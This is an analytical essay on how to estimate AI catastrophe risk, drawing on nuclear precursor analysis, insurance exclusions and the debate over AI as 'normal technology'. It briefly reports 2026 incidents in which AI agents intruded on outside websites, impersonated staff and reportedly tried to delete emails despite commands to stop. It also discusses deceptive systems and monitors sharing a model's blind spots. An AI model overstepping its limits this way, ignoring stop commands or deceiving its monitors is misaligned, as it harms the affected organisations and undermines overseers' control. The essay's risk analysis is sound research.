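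Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also assess single events this way. Given the failures that occurred, they calculate the chance that the remaining systems would have failed too. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In the example, the chance on the day the generators failed was 1 in 100, so that day would count as a significant precursor even though nobody was hurt.

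In 2026 several AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, intruded on organisations without their consent. According to the OECD monitor, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department's website in June, and the prime minister later announced a new AI safety regulator. The AI Incident Database records that in late October, agents in tests run by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. The database's earlier entries include an agent that reportedly tried to delete a researcher's emails despite commands to stop (listed by Atherton).

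These events resemble precursors. They show that the barriers meant to keep an agent within its task can fail outside the laboratory, so any estimate that assumes the barriers always hold is wrong. They also give investigators specific failures to study and fix.

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from these incidents, analysts would need three things that they have for reactors but mostly lack for AI. One is the number of runs in which an intrusion could have happened. Three intrusions in 1,000 test runs would be a rate of 3 in 1,000, while three in 3 million would be a rate of 1 in a million. Developers would have to publish how often they run agents in comparable conditions, along with the intrusions that nobody outside noticed.

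Analysts also need to know the later steps in the sequence. Engineers know which failures lead from a power cut to a damaged core, and they can test the pump. There is no agreed list of the steps from a website intrusion to mass casualties, and no measured failure rate for each. The Australian and Epoch cases give no information about the later steps, because neither got that far. The two cases may also belong to different sequences. An agent that attacks a real website because its testers failed to isolate it has a different fault from one that understands its limits and ignores them, and only the second is good evidence of misalignment.

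The remaining requirement is knowing whether the barriers fail independently. If they do, three barriers that each fail once in 100 times would all fail once in a million. But if whatever defeats the first barrier also defeats the other two one time in ten, all three fail about once in 1,000. Reactors also have shared weaknesses, which analysts try to model. The problem could be worse for AI if one model monitors the work of a similar model, since both might make the same mistake.

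Reactor designs also change slowly, so decades of records remain relevant. Developers replace AI models within months, and each new model may be more obedient or better at getting past a barrier. The 2026 intrusions are therefore good reason to raise a very low estimate of the risk, but we can't work out from them how high the estimate should be.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could eventually measure AI harm in money, because an insurer must price each risk it accepts. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), lawsuits over AI are growing in number and variety, from discrimination by software that screens job applicants to deepfakes that invade people's privacy. It is often unclear who is responsible or whether an existing policy covers the claim.

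Some insurers have responded by limiting their cover for AI. Tom's Hardware reported in late 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed wording would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, even if AI was only a small part of the product. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover.

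Other insurers sell cover for AI specifically. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer policies, through a start-up called Armilla, for firms that face claims because an AI tool performed worse than expected. The insurer assesses the tool before selling the policy, so it has a baseline for judging later performance. This suits frequent errors by a single firm's chatbot, but it would not cover systemic harms such as lost trust, because no customer could bring a claim for them.

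An exclusion does not show that insurers expect AI to do great harm on average. Kalinich of Aon described a fear of a thousand losses at once, and the risk of that depends on how many firms rely on the same model. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, the 1-in-200-year loss was about $19 million if the claims were independent and $1 billion if one cause triggered them all. The 1-in-200-year loss would be $100 million if the policyholders relied in equal numbers on ten AI models, each with a 1% yearly chance of a fault that affected all its users.

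An insurer could learn little from a few years of claims about which of these cases it faced. The chance of five years without a claim is about 60% with ten models and about 95% with one. An insurer that cannot find out which models its customers depend on therefore has a reason to exclude AI even if its claims so far have been low. Unless a government provides a backstop, those customers and the people they harm would then bear the loss, and it would not appear in insurers' figures.

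## Whether the precedents support ranking systemic AI harms first

Many systemic AI harms never lead to an insurance claim or appear in an official total. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, under one condition, these harms matter more than AI catastrophes. The older cases support part of their argument, because they show how easily governments overlook recurring harm and how wrong risk estimates can be. But they do not support ranking systemic harms first, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

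### The claim and its later clarifications

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, systemic harms become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". The catastrophic risks they discuss come from accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. They use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will take decades to spread and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The term still allows for large effects, since they compare AI with electricity.

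Their reason is that systemic harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, which amplifies instabilities that society already has. These harms can occur without any AI system escaping human control. Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and inequality.

This reason separates systemic harms from misalignment but not from misuse, because a terrorist who uses AI to help make a pathogen is also using it for his own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor put terrorism and cyberwarfare in that category, alongside the erosion of democracy and business practices that increase inequality. To rank systemic harms above catastrophic misuse, they also need to argue that misuse can be contained.

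*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates Narayanan and Kapoor's core thesis that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so society has many chances to intervene. They also say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one without the other. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

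Narayanan and Kapoor gave a second clarification in May 2026, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By their account, he accepts their view of the labour market but expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many fields. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of adoption by organisations. The danger of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, known as the offence–defence balance. Evidence that AI is changing the economy slowly is therefore not evidence that catastrophic misuse is unlikely.

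### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but further research could settle the question. The asteroid 2024 YR4 was speculative because it was always going to either hit the Earth or miss, and better measurements showed which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because the uncertainty is about how future events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

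Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. They reply that a system this literal would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If someone sent it to fetch paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that only pretended to behave well would be harder to catch. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to detect it.

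The main published reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well as AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Currently unknown facts, such as a government's secret plans or how future AI systems will behave, could settle either disagreement. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war, but sees this as a difference of degree.

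A weaker version of the distinction holds, since some risks are easier to investigate than others, but it gives no reason to rank a risk low. Suppose a hazard has a 90% chance of being impossible and a 10% chance of having a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. Its probability for next year is 1 in 10,000, the same as for a hazard known to have exactly that probability. Research could change the estimate for the first hazard, however, by showing either that it needs no precautions or that it is ten times as likely as estimated.

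Asteroid policy followed this reasoning. Every large asteroid with an uncertain orbit was a speculative risk, and governments paid astronomers to find out which ones threatened Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree that misalignment deserves similar research, because they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy. The disagreement is about what to do before the research is finished.

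### The objection to catastrophe probabilities

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that without similar past events or a reliable model, forecasters have only their personal judgment.

Their best evidence is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants, who included "superforecasters" (people selected for their accuracy on earlier questions), spent months trying to persuade one another and then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

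| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

These differences are large enough to change whether a government ranks AI extinction above or below respiratory pandemics. If extinction means 8 billion deaths, spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' median implies about 390,000 expected deaths a year and the AI experts' median about 3.1 million. Madhav and colleagues' estimate for respiratory pandemics is between the two, at 2.5 million.

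Past accuracy can't show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which of them was better. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections might therefore put a 1-in-a-million risk at 1%, and no one could detect the error from her record.

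A product manager at Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that forecasts make people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to forecast the next few years of AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such forecasts, but it does not solve the problem of testing estimates of very rare events.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept probability estimates for asteroid impacts because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and a collision is a purely physical event. The Dutch flood standards meet these conditions fairly well, since they started from tide records and the physics of storms. Pandemic models meet them poorly because they depend on how people and governments behave, but they are still good enough to place pandemics among the major causes of death. Social uncertainty alone therefore does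 not make a probability useless for policy.

However, the pandemic modellers had measurements from real outbreaks, and AI forecasters have nothing comparable. So the objection is persuasive against the existing estimates of AI extinction risk, but less persuasive as a rule about every hazard that involves people. It is also weaker for smaller AI catastrophes, such as a cyber attack on a power grid, because analysts can at least break the attack into steps and study each one.

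### What the older cases offer in support

Recurring losses can be very large and still escape attention, as those from small disasters did before the UN began to count them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI incident databases rely on journalists, whose coverage is selective and biased. A low count of systemic harms is therefore weak evidence that the harms are small, though it doesn't show that they are larger than catastrophic ones. In the UN's fuller count, large disasters still caused most of the deaths.

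The precedents also show that models of rare events can be badly wrong. The estimated toll of pandemic influenza more than doubled between two studies, although no influenza pandemic occurred in between. If estimates based on centuries of deaths can change this much, a government should be very cautious about imposing costly restrictions because of an AI forecast that isn't based on data.

In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor set a higher bar for some policies than for others. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it has of the following features:

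- It restricts an activity because of expected harm, not harm that has already happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who would not be directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

Most of the older policies for rare catastrophes would easily meet this standard. Dikes and telescopes cost taxpayers money but do not stop anyone from publishing research or selling a product. The Dutch limit on industrial accidents is closer to a restriction on AI, because it lets the government refuse a permit over an accident that has never happened. But even that restriction falls on the company that would run the plant. The precedents therefore support spending on possible AI catastrophes more clearly than they support banning the release of AI models.

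Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred alternative is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. Their examples include early warning systems, better defences for hospitals and power grids, checks on orders for synthetic biological materials, and support for a free press. They originally presented resilience as a response to catastrophic risks, and the 2025 guide adds that it helps with more diffuse ones. Its great advantage is that a government can begin without agreeing on the probability of each hazard. For example, staff who can restore a hospital's computers are useful after an ordinary criminal attack, an accident or an attack by a misaligned AI.

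But a government still has to decide how much resilience to buy. Preparing only for fairly common events could leave most of the expected harm unaddressed, as with the proposed 1-in-20-year standard for epidemics. A hospital that can work for two days without its computers is prepared for common attacks but may be helpless in one that lasts a month. Whether it should prepare for a month depends on how likely such a long attack is.

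Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can often restrict a few AI companies on its own. Their diagnosis is plausible, and Madhav and colleagues describe a similar neglect of pandemic preparedness between crises. If it is right, a government could reject restrictions, promise resilience instead and then fail to deliver it.

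Some of their recommendations depend on the ranking. They expect most resilience policies to help whatever happens with AI, but they put one group, which includes releasing powerful models openly, in a separate category. Open release would increase competition and give defenders better tools if AI is normal technology, but they acknowledge that it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government deciding on open release has to consider how likely that second outcome is.

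### Ranking by size without probabilities

If AI catastrophes have no usable probability, nobody can calculate their expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such calculations. But without that probability, Narayanan and Kapoor also cannot show that systemic harms have a larger expected loss than catastrophes.

Suppose systemic AI harms were as bad as 100,000 deaths a year, and an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. Their expected losses would be equal if the catastrophe had a 1 in 80,000 chance of happening each year, or about 0.1% by the end of the century. Anyone who ranks the systemic harms first by expected loss is assuming a lower probability than that, whether or not they state one. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people instead, the threshold would be 1 in 100 a year, and it is much easier to believe that the probability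 is below that.

Their essay also describes what they regard as the median outcome for AI. A median forecast is reasonable for planning schools or labour policy, but it is a poor way to compare a frequent harm with a rare catastrophe, because it leaves out every catastrophe with a probability below 50%. Hazard B from the earlier example kills nobody in the median year.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their argument is conditional and causal, not a comparison of expected losses. If AI is normal technology, people will test systems before trusting them and institutions will limit what those systems can do. Catastrophes would then be unlikely, and we can conclude this without estimating a probability. Similarly, an engineer can say that a bridge with several independent supports is safer than a bridge with one, without calculating how often either will collapse.

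This reply explains why the ranking might be correct if AI is normal, but a government has to act without knowing whether it is. Suppose the government is 90% confident that AI is normal, and that in this case systemic harms are as bad as 100,000 deaths a year while catastrophes cause 10,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose that if AI is not normal, systemic harms are the same but there is a 1-in-100 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills a billion people, or 10 million expected deaths a year. Weighted by the probability of each case, catastrophes cause about 1 million expected deaths a year, which is about ten times as bad as the systemic harms. With these invented figures, systemic harms would rank first only if the government were more than 99.1% confident that AI is normal.

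Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that level of confidence. They write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong, and a small chance of error matters most when the error would be wholesale. They could correctly object that the 10 million figure has no better basis than the forecasts they reject, so the example cannot show that catastrophes rank first. It does show that their argument supports only the claim that systemic harms matter more if AI is normal, not the claim that they matter more regardless.

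COVID-19 showed that a hazard missing from the disease rankings can still be large. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two groups of commentators. One extrapolated from the growth of the outbreak in China and expected a pandemic. The other doubted that the worst outcomes were likely, arguing that most things do not change quickly and that the world is hard to model. The first group was right, although its forecast rested on assumptions that were unconfirmed at the time.

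One success is limited evidence, as the AI Futures Project recognises when it mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. COVID-19 also resembled earlier pandemics, whereas extinction by AI has no precedent. Still, the example is a reason not to wait for certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor do favour acting on catastrophic AI risk, but through policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Using that test alone could rule out measures that are worth having only if the risk is substantial. Asteroid surveys would fail a similar test, because they would be worthless if no asteroid could ever hit the Earth.

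### Where AI differs from the older hazards

Attackers, unlike asteroids, respond to what defenders do. Suppose 100 criminals can choose between two ways of breaking into hospitals, one that works 10% of the time and one that works 8% of the time. They all choose the first, and 10 succeed. If hospitals then block the first method completely, a model that ignores the criminals' response predicts no further break-ins, but the criminals switch to the second method and 8 succeed. Records of past attacks are therefore a less reliable guide to future losses than records of floods.

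Defenders adapt too, and Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is from cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. The tools were freely available to attackers, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a standard part of their work. The transition was still painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

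Narayanan and Kapoor extend this argument to biology. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at each of these points. This is a good reason to strengthen controls there, but cybersecurity is weak evidence that they would be enough. A company can send users a software fix within days, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop and distribute, so defences that usually catch up eventually may be adequate against computer crime but far too slow for a pandemic.

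AI systems also change faster than most older hazards. Ethan Zuckerman, a sympathetic critic writing in Prospect, objects that the word "normal" suggests AI will behave in understandable ways, as earlier technologies did. He cites a day in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok malfunctioned on most of the questions it received. The AI agents that attacked real websites in 2026 are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. In their framework, harm comes from deployment, and testing keeps unreliable systems out of important jobs. But those agents affected outside organisations while their developers or evaluators were still testing them. The known damage was small, but testing can't fully protect society if the tests themselves can cause harm.

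The lack of a stable record is a problem for both sides. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths caused by AI would be too small to show a reliable trend. Any estimate based on it would probably put the chance of extinction very low, but would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about. A count of job losses or cases of discrimination would also describe current systems.

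Predictions of social harm have also been unreliable. The 2025 guide says nobody knows what AI's social effects will be over the next three to five years. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this had not happened as of 2025. Few people foresaw that chatbots would reinforce some users' delusions. Policymakers who distrust forecasts of catastrophe for lack of a record should be almost as cautious about forecasts of social harm. The main difference is that some social harm is already happening, so researchers can begin to measure it.

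Earlier technologies are a limited reference class for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity, computers and the internet to predict how AI will spread, and they accept that people can draw qualitative lessons from history without being able to derive a probability from it. But even a perfect safety record would not rule out a substantial risk. If 20 earlier technologies had each carried a 14% chance of global catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them caused one. A safe history of that length is evidence that new technologies do not usually cause catastrophe, but it cannot show that the chance for the next one is below 1%, let alone 1 in 80,000 a year.

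### Whether chronic harms make a catastrophe more likely

So far, both sides have treated systemic harms and catastrophes as separate items to rank. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that this separation is "epistemically unsound" for existential risks. She distinguishes two ways in which AI could lead to human extinction or permanent collapse. In a *decisive* catastrophe, an extremely capable AI system causes the disaster abruptly. In an *accumulative* one, smaller harms weaken society over time until it cannot recover from a shock it would once have survived.

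Her main illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has weakened democracy, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyber attack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information resist attempts to restore order, and governments overwhelmed at home cannot cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each earlier harm was survivable, but together they left society unable to respond to the blackout.

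A hypothetical example shows how this would affect a ranking. Suppose a shock such as a continental blackout has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a resilient society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from it. If failure would kill a billion people, that gives 100,000 expected deaths a year. Now suppose chronic AI harms kill 50,000 people a year directly and also raise the chance of failure to 3%. Expected deaths from collapse then rise to 300,000 a year.

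| Situation | Direct deaths from chronic harms | Expected deaths from collapse | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic harms and shocks | 50,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| Shocks only | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chronic harms only | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

If the two were ranked as separate entries, collapse would appear six times as large as the chronic harms. But ending the chronic harms would save 250,000 lives a year, five times their direct toll, while preventing the shocks would save 300,000. These figures add up to more than the total number of deaths because either measure would prevent the same 200,000. However those 200,000 deaths were divided between the entries, a government could not tell from the ranking how many deaths each measure would prevent.

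Kasirzadeh does not estimate how much chronic harms weaken society, and the result depends almost entirely on that figure. If they raised the chance of failure from 1% to only 1.1%, ending them would save 60,000 lives a year instead of 250,000. One objection she answers is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports her point about how far a shock can spread, but not the further claim that recovery would fail, since most economies and health systems did recover.

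The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to monitor critical systems for early warning signs, and suggests testing her hypothesis with simulations. Her hypothesis is still untested, so her scenario shows that chronic harms could matter in this way but not how likely that is. The UK government accepts the same link in principle, saying that chronic risks can make emergencies more likely and more serious.

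Narayanan and Kapoor say that their change of emphasis roughly matches Kasirzadeh's distinction, but her scenario still relies heavily on attackers, while they worry about the present course of capitalism. They also differ from her in thinking that systemic harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to become existential, so they cannot use most of the extra 200,000 deaths in the example to support their ranking. If they did, the importance of systemic harms would depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which they say nobody can estimate.

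The link between the two kinds of harm also complicates policies against catastrophe. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and many separate bodies to monitor chronic harms. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and make many services depend on the same models. Suppose a licensing law lowered the yearly chance of a shock from 1% to 0.9%, but the resulting concentration raised the chance of failing to recover from 3% to 3.5%. Expected deaths from collapse would rise from 300,000 to 315,000 a year.
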